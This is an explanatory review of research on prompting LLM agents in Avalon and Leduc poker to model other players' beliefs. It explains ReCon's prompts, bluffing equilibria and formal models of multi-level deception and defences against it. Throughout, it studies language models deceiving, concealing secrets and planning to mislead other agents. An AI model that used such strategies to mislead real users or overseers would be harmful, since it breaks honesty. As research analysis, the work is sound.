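# Prompting Avalon and poker agents to reason about others' beliefs, and whether it improves their deception

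## What is being tested when an agent is told to reason about other minds?

Avalon is a board game of hidden roles in which a loyal majority tries to complete a series of quests and a few traitors try to make them fail. One loyal player, Merlin, knows who the traitors are and wants the others to keep them off the quest teams, but cannot simply name them. If the loyal side wins the quests, a traitor called the Assassin gets one guess at Merlin's identity, and a correct guess wins the game for the traitors. Merlin therefore has to warn allies clearly enough that they can act on it, without the Assassin noticing.

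*Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a blunt example of a chatbot failing to reason about other minds. While playing Merlin, the model objected to a team by announcing that it was Merlin and that the team included an evil player. The paper's remedy, called Recursive Contemplation, or ReCon, adds instructions for the model to guess the other players' roles, draft a speech, describe how the others would hear it, and revise it before speaking. *Suspicion-Agent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses comparable instructions for card games, in which GPT-4 estimates the opponent's hand and describes how its own play looks to the opponent.

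Both groups reported better results with the instructions than without them and credited the gain to reasoning about other minds. The gain could mean that the model deceives better, is harder to deceive, or only plays the game better. The correct explanation depends on what each instruction asks for and what each experiment measures.

### The two games

Wang and colleagues use the six-player form of Avalon. The four good players are Merlin, Percival and two Loyal Servants of Arthur. The two evil players, Morgana and the Assassin, know each other. Merlin knows who the evil players are. Percival knows which two players are Merlin and Morgana but not which is which, and Morgana tries to convince him that she is Merlin. The Loyal Servants start out knowing only their own role.

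In each round, a leader proposes a team for the next quest, and the players discuss it and vote. If a majority approves, the team goes on the quest; otherwise, the next player becomes leader. Each team member then secretly supports or sabotages the quest. Only evil players may sabotage it, and a single sabotage makes it fail. Evil wins if three of the possible five quests fail. If three succeed, the Assassin guesses which player is Merlin, and good wins only if the guess is wrong. The Assassin already knows who Morgana is, which leaves four candidates, so a random guess is right one time in four.

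In Avalon, both sides have something to hide. Evil players pretend to be good, and they can do this through actions, such as supporting an early quest, as well as through what they say. Merlin, who is on the good side, pretends to have no special knowledge, so an experiment on good players can still test how well an agent keeps a secret.

Leduc Hold'em is a two-player poker game with a deck of six cards: two Jacks, two Queens and two Kings. Each player gets one private card, and a single public card appears between two rounds of betting. A player whose private card matches the public card has a pair and wins; otherwise, the higher private card wins. In the version Guo and colleagues used, the winner of a hand gains between 1 and 14 chips. A player can also win by getting the other to fold, so a player with a Jack can bluff and beat a Queen with a well-timed raise.

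### Hidden facts and beliefs about them

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict what they will do. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) includes in its definition that these states may differ from one's own and from reality, which is the part that matters most for deception. The standard test in developmental psychology is the false-belief task, in which a child must predict how someone will act on a belief the child knows is false.

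Such attributions can be nested. In the usual way of counting, which *Logic in the Lab* (2013) describes, zero-order reasoning is about facts in the world, and reasoning at each higher order is about another agent's reasoning at the order below. The examples below show the first three orders as thoughts of Merlin, when Player 5 is the Assassin, and of a poker player.

| Order | A thought in Avalon | A thought in poker |
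|---|---|---|
| Zero | Player 5 is the Assassin. | My opponent holds a King. |
| First | Player 5 believes that Player 4 is Merlin. | My opponent believes that I hold a King. |
| Second | Player 5 believes that I do not know he is the Assassin. | My opponent believes that I think she holds a Jack. |

A role or a card is a zero-order matter. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a study of play under hidden information, points out that in social-deduction games and poker the hidden state is fixed at the deal, so that the player's task is to infer someone else's unchanging secret. Often a player can do that by counting. Suppose an agent in Leduc Hold'em holds a King and the public card is a Queen. Four cards remain unseen: one King, one Queen and two Jacks. The opponent therefore has a Queen, and so a pair, with probability 1/4. Now she raises. Suppose further that in past hands she has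 raised every time with a pair, half the time with an unpaired King and a quarter of the time with a Jack. Bayes' rule gives

P(Queen | raise) = (1/4 × 1) / (1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 1/2.

The estimate has doubled, but calculating it took only a tally of the opponent's past raises, with no reference to what she thinks. Her beliefs matter when her play depends on what she thinks the agent holds. If she has a King, she will call a raise she thinks is a bluff and fold to one she thinks is backed by a pair of Queens. An agent deciding whether to raise with a Jack therefore needs some estimate of how she will interpret the raise.

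In Avalon, inferring a player's role overlaps somewhat with inferring their beliefs, because each role comes with certain knowledge and goals. An agent that identifies Player 5 as the Assassin can immediately conclude that Player 5 knows who Morgana is and wants the quests to fail. The agent still can't tell from the role alone whom Player 5 suspects of being Merlin.

The literature on game-playing agents uses the labels more loosely. ReCon's first-order step has the agent infer the other players' roles, and Suspicion-Agent's has it infer the opponent's habits, probable hand and likely responses. In both, the second-order step has the agent infer how others see it, which on the strict count is usually a first-order question. This loose usage is common. *Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023), for instance, gives "What is Player 1's keyword?"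 as its example of first-order theory of mind. In these papers, then, a first-order module infers what another player holds, thinks or intends, and in practice its output is often a guess at a card or role. A second-order module infers what another player believes about the agent.

The mismatch limits what a good score can prove. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* adopts two criteria for a valid test from the psychologists Quesque and Rossetti. The task must require telling another's mental state apart from one's own knowledge, and it must rule out simpler explanations such as associative learning or keyword matching. Guessing a card correctly doesn't meet the first criterion because a card isn't a mental state, but a model that knows it is Merlin can meet it by correctly answering "does the Assassin suspect me?" The second criterion is harder to meet in a famous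 game. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest that a model's willingness to deceive in Avalon may come from imitating evil players in its training text.

### Modules and ablations

A prompted module is a separate instruction to the model, and the model's written response goes into the prompt for the next step. Suspicion-Agent has a module in which the model estimates the probability of each card the opponent might hold, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. These estimates then go into the prompt for making a plan. The module changes the text the model reads when it chooses an action, but not the model's weights.

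Writing down other players' beliefs may help a model act on them, even when it could have inferred them anyway. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that, on current evidence, models match people on static theory-of-mind tests, but the connections between their representations of belief and their planning are brittle and often rely on explicit activation. A theory-of-mind module would supply that activation just before the move. Such a module may be unnecessary, however, since the poker agents in *Readable Minds* (2026) built up models of their opponents without one when they had persistent memory.

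An ablation removes one part of a system and measures the change in performance. A lower score shows that the part contributed, but it is harder to tell how, because a second-order module adds several things at once: a question about other people's beliefs, a longer stretch of text before the decision and, in ReCon, a second draft of the speech. The usual comparison is with a chain-of-thought baseline, the same agent told to reason step by step but not to take anyone else's perspective, which lacks all of these additions. Removing the question about beliefs while keeping the second draft is more informative, and Wang and colleagues ran comparisons of this kind too. Even then, the ablated agent usually writes less before it acts, so a stricter control would replace the module with an equally long but irrelevant question.

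Sometimes the two agents differ in ways unrelated to the module. Wang and colleagues ran ReCon's first drafts on GPT-3.5 and its revisions on the stronger GPT-4, while their baseline used GPT-3.5 throughout. To test whether this mattered, they also ran the baseline on GPT-4. Its success rate rose from 15.0% to 40.0%, compared with 83.3% for ReCon. By simple subtraction, the better model accounts for 25 of the 68 points between the original baseline and ReCon. The rest comes from the ReCon procedure as a whole, including the second draft.

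An ablation can also separate the value of knowing a fact from the ability to infer it. *HARBOR* (2025) did this in a bidding game between agents with different personas, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One version of the tested agent knew nothing about its rivals, another received their true personas, and a third had to infer the personas and apply a strategy to them. Supplying the true personas raised the agent's profit rate from 23.45% to 26.18%, while its TrueSkill, a rating of playing strength relative to the others, stayed similar. This modest gain suggests that inferring the personas well would not have helped much more. A version with second-order belief did not always earn higher profits.

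### Four outcomes, and what measures them

"Better at deception" can mean at least four things in this literature: creating a false belief, hiding a secret, detecting someone else's lie, and winning.

The first is deception in the ordinary philosophical sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Deception therefore requires that someone come to hold the false belief, but lying does not, so an evil Avalon player who swears loyalty and convinces nobody has lied without deceiving anyone. A player can also deceive without making a statement, for example by raising with a Jack in poker or voting to support an early quest in Avalon.

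The entry reports a dispute over whether concealment, or keeping someone "in the dark", counts as deception, since a person can be ignorant without being mistaken. If the Assassin finishes the game with no idea who Merlin is, Merlin has kept a secret. But if Merlin deliberately convinces him that Player 4, a Loyal Servant, is Merlin, that is deception on anyone's account. A successful deceiver usually does both. Alon, Barnby and colleagues hold that a manipulator must create false beliefs and also avoid disclosing its true intentions. *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* cites work in which children of about four, when hiding a toy, begin to choose false tracks appropriately. They reason that the seeker will not know where the toy is and will think it is where the tracks lead.

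The most direct way to measure an induced belief is to ask the agent that was targeted. *Confident at the moment of action* describes MafiaScope, a tool that does this for the party game Mafia. After every public utterance, it asks a copy of each agent about roles, so that the answers never enter the game. It then scores the answers against the true roles and compares them with later votes. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) sets the target belief in advance. Its agents send characters into different rooms so that what they see there will lead them to that belief, and the agents do better when the belief does not require deceiving anyone.

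Bluff rate is a weaker measure because it counts attempts, whether or not they work. Raise rate, which Guo and colleagues report, is weaker still because it combines raises on a King with raises on a Jack. A fold by the better hand would show that a bluff worked. Measures of restraint in Avalon also count attempts. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) counted games in which evil players let early quests succeed to gain trust. With GPT-5.1, this happened in 9 of 12 games at medium or high reasoning effort and in none of 6 at low effort, although the rate was 36% across 76 other low-effort games. The count shows a deceptive plan becoming more common, but a separate measurement would be needed to tell whether the other players' trust rose.

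The Assassin's guess is the closest thing to a direct test of concealment in Avalon, but it depends on the Assassin's skill as well as Merlin's discretion. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare pairs of speeches and pick the one that exposed less. This measures how much a speech gives away to a reader who is not playing to win. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) instead had GPT-4-Turbo read transcripts of Mafia games without the role information and try to name the mafia. It did worse on games between language models than on games between people, and Kao and colleagues concluded that the models deceive more effectively. The result better supports the narrower claim that the models conceal their roles more effectively, because blending in is closer to concealment than to inducing a belief.

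Detecting lies is a separate skill from telling them. *WOLF* (2025), a test built on the game Werewolf, cites an earlier study in which models lied and were easily fooled by others' lies. It also notes that the best-known Werewolf test before it recorded wins and eliminations, but not which statements were lies or which lies anyone caught. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), on Chinese-language Werewolf, warns that a player's role does not establish whether an individual statement is true. In the sample Avalon game that Wang and colleagues print, Morgana opens by praising Player 3's insightful grasp of the game before Player 3 has spoken. This could be an evil player's flattery, but it could equally be the filler that language models produce in any role, as the good players in that game also praise one another for very little.

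Winning depends on all of this and much else. A higher win rate for evil in Avalon may mean that the evil players lied well or that the good players voted badly. Good can win more often because Merlin hides better, because the Loyal Servants see through more lies, or because someone keeps better track of who was on the failed quests. Chip totals in poker have the same weakness, because an agent can do better by folding bad hands sooner, without misleading anyone. They are also noisy, since a lead of 25 chips over 100 hands of Leduc Hold'em is less than two pots of the maximum size.

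## Why should an extra level of belief help a deceiver?

A poker player can bluff profitably using only the rules of the game, without knowing anything about the opponent. Reasoning about the opponent's beliefs is useful only if it earns more than bluffing this way, so this is the baseline for comparison.

### Bluffing from the pot and the bet

Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, analyse a game with a single bet. The bettor holds either a hand that is sure to win or one that is sure to lose, and only the bettor knows which. If the bettor checks, the stronger hand takes the pot of P chips. If the bettor bets B chips, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding B chips, and then the stronger hand takes everything. Real poker comes close to this in the last betting round, when one player's visible cards are ahead and the other player may have completed a stronger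 hand.

A bettor who never bluffs gives the opponent an easy decision. She can fold to every bet, and the strong hands earn nothing beyond the pot. If the bettor bluffs too often, on the other hand, she should call every time. Somewhere in between is a share of bluffs, x, at which she does equally well by calling and by folding. When she calls, she gains P + B if the bet was a bluff and loses B if it wasn't, so the balance is at

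x(P + B) = (1 − x)B, which gives x = B / (P + 2B).

She can make the bettor indifferent in the same way. A bluff gains P when she folds and loses B when she calls. If she calls with probability c, bluffing is worth the same as checking when

(1 − c)P = cB, which gives c = P / (P + B).

With a pot of 2 chips and a bet of 2, one bet in three should be a bluff, and the opponent should call half the time. These are equilibrium strategies, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy if the other doesn't. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average if the players take each seat equally often.

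Suppose each player put one of the two chips in the pot, and the bettor has the winning hand half the time. In 100 hands, the bettor then bets all 50 winners and 25 of the 50 losers, for an average profit of 0.5 chips a hand, however often the opponent calls. If the bettor never bluffed, the opponent could hold that profit to zero by always folding. Against an opponent who calls half the time, the bluffs only break even, and the profit comes from the winning hands, which now get called.

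The right number of bluffs depends on the cards as well as the bet. Friedman's 1971 paper *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* considers a bettor who has the winning hand only a quarter of the time. With a pot-sized bet, this player should bluff with one losing hand in six, compared with one in two in the example above, but bluffs still make up a third of all bets. Smaller bets call for fewer bluffs, and the magazine Card Player says bluffs should be 25% of bets when the bet is half the pot. If the bettor has the winning hand often enough, which is at least two-thirds of the time for a pot-sized bet, the opponent should always fold and the bettor can bluff with every losing hand.

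None of these formulas refers to a particular opponent. Whoever derived them had to consider what a sensible opponent would do, but a player who follows them needs only the odds, the sizes of the pot and the bet, and a way of choosing at random. The algorithm CFR+ also bluffs occasionally without modelling the player it faces. It computes a near-equilibrium strategy for Leduc Hold'em, and it beat Suspicion-Agent by 22 chips over 100 hands in experiments by Guo and colleagues.

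### Profiting from a particular opponent

Now suppose that this opponent folds 70% of the time instead of 50%. Each bluff earns

0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 chips.

The equilibrium bettor gains nothing from the opponent's mistake and still makes 0.5 chips a hand, because the extra pots won by bluffing only make up for the calls that winning hands no longer get. A bettor who responds by bluffing with every losing hand makes 0.7. This is exploitation, which means departing from equilibrium to profit from a particular opponent's mistakes. It is risky, because the bettor makes nothing if the opponent notices and starts calling every bet.

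Exploiting an opponent can also mean deceiving them less. If the opponent folds only 30% of the time, each bluff loses 0.8 chips on average, and the best response is to stop bluffing. An agent with a better model of its opponent will therefore bluff more against some players and less against others, so a higher bluff rate does not by itself show better modelling.

So far the agent has needed only the opponent's folding rate, which it can estimate by counting folds, though a good estimate takes many bets. An opponent who folds half the time will still fold at least 14 times in about 6% of 20-bet samples. If the agent knew how she would respond to every possible bet, and her responses never changed, knowing her beliefs would add nothing, because it could calculate the expected profit of each action from her responses alone.

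Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, call this approach black-box manipulation. The deceiver learns which actions produce which reactions and exploits the pattern without modeling the victim's reasoning. This typically requires a victim who does not adapt and enough contact to learn the pattern. A model of beliefs is useful when those conditions fail. Suppose the opponent folds 70% of the time because she thinks the agent is cautious. Once she has called a bet and seen that the agent had a worthless hand, she will probably fold less. An agent that understood why she was folding could expect this change at once, but one that just counted her folds would detect it only after losing several more bluffs. The agent that understood her reasoning could also plan ahead by betting only strong hands early, letting her see them, and saving its bluffs for a bigger pot.

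Alon and colleagues describe how the deceiver's action changes the victim's belief, which changes the victim's strategy, which in turn changes what the deceiver earns in later rounds. The deceiver may accept a loss now to earn more later. In earlier work they cite, simulated buyers feigned interest in an item they didn't want so that the seller would misjudge their preferences and lower the price of the one they did want.

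### How much each order adds

The theories behind these models usually arrange players in levels. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player follows a simple rule without modelling anyone, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) tested how much each additional order of theory of mind helps by having simulated agents of different orders compete.

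In rock–paper–scissors, a zero-order agent whose opponent has mostly played paper expects paper again and plays scissors. A first-order agent considers its own record too. If it has mostly played paper, it infers that the opponent expects more paper and will play scissors, so it plays rock. A second-order agent allows for an opponent who reasons like a first-order agent. If that opponent has mostly played paper, the agent infers that the opponent expects scissors and will play rock, so it plays paper.

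These simulated agents follow the strict count of orders, and by that count the question in Suspicion-Agent's second-order module is first-order. Adding the module therefore best matches the simulated agents' step from zero to first order.

The agents do not know how deeply their opponents reason, so they weigh the predictions from every order of theory of mind they can use. Each agent starts with no confidence in its higher orders and raises its confidence in one when that order predicts a move that the lower orders missed. In one of the paper's examples, an agent estimates from past games that its opponent has a 50% chance of playing rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, so it would play paper. But its first-order reasoning, in which it has 90% confidence, predicts that the opponent will play paper. Combining the two predictions gives 5% rock, 93% paper and 2% scissors, so the agent plays scissors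 instead.

De Weerd and colleagues used four games:

- ordinary rock–paper–scissors;
- a version with five moves, each of which loses to exactly one other;
- rock–paper–scissors–lizard–Spock, in which each of the five moves loses to two others;
- Limited Bidding, in which both players have tokens numbered 1 to 5 and play one per round, the higher token wins the round, and no token can be used twice.

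In all four games, a player who chooses at random is following the equilibrium strategy and breaks even on average. A positive average score therefore measures how much an agent exploits its opponent. Agents played each of the first three games 20 times in a row against the same opponent, and Limited Bidding 50 times. The opponent was usually one order below them.

The first two orders gave a clear advantage. In Limited Bidding, first-order agents beat zero-order ones on average unless they learned very slowly. Second-order agents also beat first-order ones, but their average score was 0.13 lower, on a scale from −1 to 1, than first-order agents had scored against zero-order ones. Third-order agents barely outperformed second-order ones, and a fourth order added nothing. In *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014) later found similarly diminishing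 returns beyond the second order among trading agents.

De Weerd and colleagues attribute the smaller gain from third-order reasoning to how a second-order opponent reacts. When the opponent meets a third-order agent, none of its predictions work, so it loses confidence in them and falls back towards zero-order play. Once the third-order agent adjusts, the opponent's predictions start working again and it returns to second-order play. This constant switching makes the opponent hard to predict. Rock–paper–scissors also has only three moves, so the deeper orders run out of distinct predictions, but this is not the main explanation, since the third order did little better in the five-move version.

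Predictability also matters at lower orders of theory of mind. In rock–paper–scissors–lizard–Spock, two moves beat any given move, so an agent that correctly models what its opponent expects may still be unable to tell which of two equally good replies the opponent will choose. Theory of mind gave a smaller advantage in that game, and second-order agents could rely on a positive average score only if they learned quickly. De Weerd and colleagues suggest that a weaker player could protect itself by choosing less than perfectly rationally, for example by picking each move with a probability proportional to its expected payoff. Bluffing randomly, as an equilibrium strategy does, offers the same kind of protection.

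In additional experiments, agents playing simple games such as rock–paper–scissors seemed to benefit more from remembering the opponent's past behaviour than from representing her mental states. In Limited Bidding, theory of mind had benefits beyond those of memory. The benefit of memory complicates the comparison with language-model agents, because a prompt that asks about an opponent's beliefs may also lead the model to review the history of play more carefully.

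These simulations support the claim that modelling an opponent's expectations helps an agent predict and exploit her. They provide less support for claims about deception, because none of the four games has a hidden card or role to lie about. The agents also choose whichever move scores best under their current predictions, and never choose one because it will mislead the opponent later.

### Deceiving an agent that models less

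Alon and colleagues study agents that plan to mislead. They use the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (IPOMDP), a model in which each agent is uncertain about the others and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A depth-0 agent tries to work out what type of player it faces but assumes this player has no model of it. A depth-1 agent models a depth-0 opponent, including that opponent's beliefs. Depth 1 is roughly where the second-order module begins in prompted agents.

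A shallower agent is vulnerable because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the explanations the agent already has. A depth-0 agent's explanations don't include "this player knows how I draw conclusions and is acting to mislead me", so it will settle on a simpler one no matter how much evidence it collects. It cannot simply add the missing explanation, because a full model of a deeper opponent would have to contain a model of the agent itself.

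The main example is an ultimatum game repeated over 12 rounds. In each round, a sender offers a share of one unit of money, and if the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing. The depth-0 receiver considers three types of sender, one that makes random offers and two that try to keep as much as they can above a fixed minimum. Rejecting offers can push the two self-interested types to offer more, but it has no effect on a random sender, so the receiver should accept anything a random sender offers.

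The depth-1 sender takes advantage of this by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which the kind of self-interested sender the receiver expects would be very unlikely to make, and then cuts its offers sharply. Since a random sender is equally likely to make any offer, a run of low ones does not expose the pretence. Throughout the game, the receiver believed the sender was random and kept accepting its offers. On average, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's minimum.

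A second game is closer to a poker bluff. One of two payoff tables is chosen at random, and only the row player may know which. The players choose a row and a column at the same time for 12 rounds and learn their winnings only at the end. The table entries show what the row player wins and the column player loses.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
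| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

An informed row player who ignores the opponent's reasoning favours the top row in Game 1 and the bottom row in Game 2. A depth-0 column player therefore takes the bottom row as a sign of Game 2 and chooses left, which would lose nothing in that game. A depth-1 row player anticipates this and opens with the bottom row in Game 1, so the column player chooses left and loses 4. The gap between the two players' rewards averaged 7 points, and the largest possible gap in a round is 8.

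A depth-2 column player sees through the bluff, takes the bottom row as a sign of Game 1, chooses right and wins 2 chips from the bluffer. The depth-1 row player has no model of an opponent who could do this, so it attributes the choice to chance. An extra level therefore helped the deceiver only when the target reasoned less deeply than the deceiver.

This result does not apply directly to a comparison of a language model with and without a second-order module, because the simulated agents have a fixed list of possible opponents, determined by their depth. GPT-4 has no such list and can consider that an opponent may be bluffing whether or not a prompt asks it to. Removing the module may make GPT-4 less likely to reason this way, but unlike a depth-0 agent, it still can.

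### Resisting a trick without understanding it

A shallower agent can still notice that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues propose a defence, named after the Hebrew letter aleph (ℵ), that makes two checks on each type of opponent the agent can imagine. The first tests whether the opponent's actions look typical of that type. In the ultimatum game, the agent simulates many sequences of offers, compresses them with gzip, and compares the results with the compressed record of the real offers. A sender who repeats the same low offer produces a record that compresses too well to be random. The second check tests whether the agent's total winnings fall within the range expected against that type.

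If every type fails, the agent concludes that its opponent is outside its model and stops acting on its beliefs about the opponent. In the ultimatum game, it then rejects every further offer, which leaves both players worse off. In the row-and-column game, it chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome. When the outmatched row player used this defence against the depth-2 opponent, it went back to the honest row and both players got zero.

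In the ultimatum game, the defence works mainly as a threat. The deeper sender can predict when the receiver will walk away, so it varies its offers and pays enough to avoid setting off either check. It still pretends to be random, but has to give up more reward to do so. With one choice of settings, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

An agent can become harder to exploit without reasoning more deeply about beliefs. In Avalon, a Loyal Servant might stop trusting a player who sounds loyal but keeps approving teams that fail, without knowing what that player is trying to make others think. Better resistance to deception in an experiment is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood the deceiver's plan.

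Under strict settings, the defence led the receiver to reject senders who really were random, and some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half against one of the deceptive senders. No single setting worked best against every sender. Alon and colleagues also warn that an innocent mistake, or a wrong assumption about how other players usually behave, can trigger the defence and produce something like paranoia.

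## How does the recursive-contemplation agent for Avalon work?

Wang and colleagues designed ReCon to help language models "identify and counteract deceptive information", according to their project page. *Boosting LLM Agents with Recursive Contemplation for Effective Deception Handling* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the later conference version, describes three failures they wanted to fix. Models playing Avalon believed other players' lies and gave away their own secrets. When they played evil roles, their written reasoning did not show the human user what they were planning. An agent that learns to keep secrets could also become a better deceiver, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people could use ReCon for this.

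### One turn as Merlin

The paper illustrates the procedure with a short example. Player 1 is Morgana, who claims to be on the good side and hopes to join the quest team. Player 5, a Loyal Servant, believes her and supports her. Player 6 is Merlin, and on his turn the model goes through these steps:

1. It updates its guess at every other player's role. As Merlin, it already knows that Player 1 is evil.
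2. It writes a private thought, which is that Merlin should be careful.
3. It drafts a speech: "Despite Player 1's evil, we can let them join the Quest team."
4. It considers how the other players would hear this draft, and concludes that hinting at Player 1's role exposes Merlin.
5. It rewrites both the thought and the speech. The new thought is that Merlin must subtly keep Player 1 off the team. The new speech calls Player 1 "a bit suspicious, particularly after the previous failed Quest."
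6. It publishes the new speech and keeps everything else private.

The draft could expose Merlin because only Merlin, the Assassin and Morgana herself know for certain that Player 1 is evil. The two evil players have little reason to announce it, so the speaker is probably Merlin. The revision bases the suspicion on the failed quest, which everyone knows about, so a Loyal Servant could have said the same thing. It could still expose Merlin, because the Assassin knows that the suspicion is correct, and Merlin is more likely than a Loyal Servant to suspect the right person.

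Wang and colleagues call steps 1 to 3 "formulation contemplation" and steps 4 and 5 "refinement contemplation". The role guess in step 1 is the "first-order perspective transition", and the question about listeners in step 4 is the "second-order perspective transition". They use these names in their ablations.

### The same turn in symbols

The paper also writes the turn as a series of equations. With P₁ to P₅ standing for the prompt templates, they are:

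G′ₖ ∼ PT1(· | H, I(Rₖ), Gₖ, P₁)

Gₖ ← G′ₖ

Tₖ ∼ Think(· | H, I(Rₖ), G′ₖ, P₂)

Sₖ ∼ Speak(· | Tₖ, G′ₖ, H, I(Rₖ), P₃)

Oₖ ∼ PT2(· | Sₖ, I(Rₖ), H, P₄)

T′ₖ, S′ₖ ∼ Ref(· | Tₖ, Sₖ, H, Oₖ, I(Rₖ), P₅)

H ← H ∪ {S′ₖ}

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| k | The player whose turn it is | Player 6 |
| H | The discussion so far, which all players can read | Morgana's claim and Player 5's support |
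| Rₖ | The player's role | Merlin |
| I(Rₖ) | The private information that comes with the role | Who the evil players are |
| Gₖ, G′ₖ | The player's guess at the others' roles, before and after the update | Player 1 is evil |
| Tₖ, Sₖ | The first private thought and the draft speech | Be careful; let Player 1 join despite being evil |
| Oₖ | The analysis of how other roles would hear the draft | The draft exposes Merlin |
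| T′ₖ, S′ₖ | The revised thought and speech | Subtly exclude Player 1; Player 1 is a bit suspicious |

PT1, Think, Speak, PT2 and Ref (short for "refine") are requests to a language model. The symbol ∼ means that the model samples the text on the left, and the dot stands for any text it might write given the material after the bar. Because the model samples its text, the same situation can produce different speeches. An arrow means that a new value replaces an old one. The last line adds the revised speech to the public discussion, where the next player will read it. Think and Speak share one printed prompt, so there are four prompts for the five requests.

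The equations only record which pieces of text go into each prompt. Despite the notation, the agent never has to calculate a probability, unlike in the Bayes' rule example for poker. Knowing what goes into each prompt is still enough to see some limits of the design.

The agent analyzes its listeners (Oₖ) using its draft speech, its private information and the discussion, but the prompt doesn't include its latest role guesses. When the agent considers how a Percival or an Assassin would interpret the speech, it therefore isn't reminded which player it thinks is Percival, though it could work this out again from the discussion.

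The agent also doesn't store its conclusions about other players' beliefs. Only the role guesses and the public discussion carry over to its next turn. If Merlin decides in one round that the Assassin suspects him, he has to reach that conclusion again in the next. In the simulations by Alon and colleagues, the deceiver profited by choosing early moves for their effect on the victim's later beliefs. ReCon has no record of beliefs to support this kind of planning, although the model might still improvise a plan.

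The agent revises its draft speech only once. "Recursive" refers to rethinking that draft, and no further step checks whether the revised speech reveals information the agent should hide.

### What the prompts request

Wang and colleagues print shortened versions of the prompts and describe them as the same in method and rationale as the originals.

The first-order prompt instructs the model to analyse the other players' roles from the dialogue. The model should consider the results of past quests, remember which roles are in the game, and be cautious about anyone who has claimed or hinted at an evil role. It should also reflect on its earlier guesses without relying on them alone. It marks its confidence in each guess as "Certain" or "Unknown", so a Loyal Servant who thinks that Player 1 is probably evil has no label for that intermediate level of confidence.

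Wang and colleagues define the step as inferring what others might be thinking, but in practice they give the model the narrower task of deducing roles. An agent playing Merlin can complete this task by writing that Player 1 is evil, without considering whether Morgana thinks her lie has worked.

*OmniToM* (2026), a test in which models label the beliefs of characters in a story, counts "A believes p" as first-order. By that definition, Merlin's belief that Player 1 is evil is first-order, but so is his belief about which quests failed.

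The next prompt has two parts, THINK and SPEAK. In THINK, which is private, the model breaks its role's main objective into smaller goals, plans from the history of the game and considers possible deception. In SPEAK, it writes its speech. Wang and colleagues suggest that this helps because the model can discuss its secrets without revealing them. Otherwise a secret can slip out, as in their sample game, where the Assassin suggests a change of team and publicly adds that this approach is "keeping me shielded from suspicion".

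The written thoughts also let people read an evil player's plans. In one example, the Assassin decides to blend in by neither fully agreeing nor fully disagreeing with a proposed team. Wang and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell whether such thoughts are genuine, but report that they consistently match the player's interests. This is weak evidence that the thoughts are genuine, because the model has instructions to pursue those interests.

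The second-order prompt has the model consider how each role might interpret and react to the draft, and look for clues in the draft that might disclose its own role. Predicting reactions requires some model of the listeners. Finding clues can be much simpler, because the agent can compare the draft with the secrets in its own prompt. "Player 1's evil" is one of those secrets, so a simple check would catch the mistake in Merlin's draft without considering the Assassin's reasoning.

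Before the game begins, Merlin's role instructions tell him to guide his team subtly and avoid "overly accusing, being too helpful". Wang and colleagues observe that the chain-of-thought baseline exposed private information even after a warning. The second-order step gives the agent a chance to apply the warning to a particular sentence before anyone hears it.

This step examines only the agent's own speech. None of the four prompts includes a question specifically about what another player wants the agent to believe, though that would be natural for an agent meant to resist deception. If ReCon helps a Loyal Servant see through Morgana, the role guesses and the instruction to consider deception probably help most directly.

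Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, adapted ReCon to ask this missing question. They used a simplified Avalon without Merlin or the Assassin to generate reasoning examples for training a lie detector. In this version, GPT-5.4 first infers who is good or evil, then considers what the players it strongly suspects want it to believe, and why. A judge model preferred these examples in 63.9% of pairs to ones from ReAct, a method that alternates between reasoning and gathering evidence. Two people who did not know the roles checked a sample of 100 pairs and almost always agreed with the judge. But the ReAct examples also had to include second-order beliefs about strong suspects, so the preference does not show that asking about those beliefs helped.

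### More than a change of perspective

In the refinement prompt, the model "observes" Player 6 and no longer speaks as him. It checks whether his behaviour suits his role and uses the analysis of listeners to improve his chances of winning. It must also aim for the result his role requires, reconsider the strategy, and remember that thoughts are private but speeches are public.

In the Merlin example, the revision changes the advice as well as making the wording more discreet. The draft recommends letting Morgana join the team, while the revision casts doubt on her. Letting an evil player onto a quest is a poor idea for the good side regardless of who is listening, so a second look at the strategy could have corrected the draft even if the agent had never considered the other players' beliefs.

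Revising for secrecy can also weaken the advice. In another example, Merlin's draft cautions against including Player 3, "who is Morgana". The revision discusses trying Players 4 and 5 and doesn't mention Player 3. This hides Merlin's knowledge, but his allies lose the warning.

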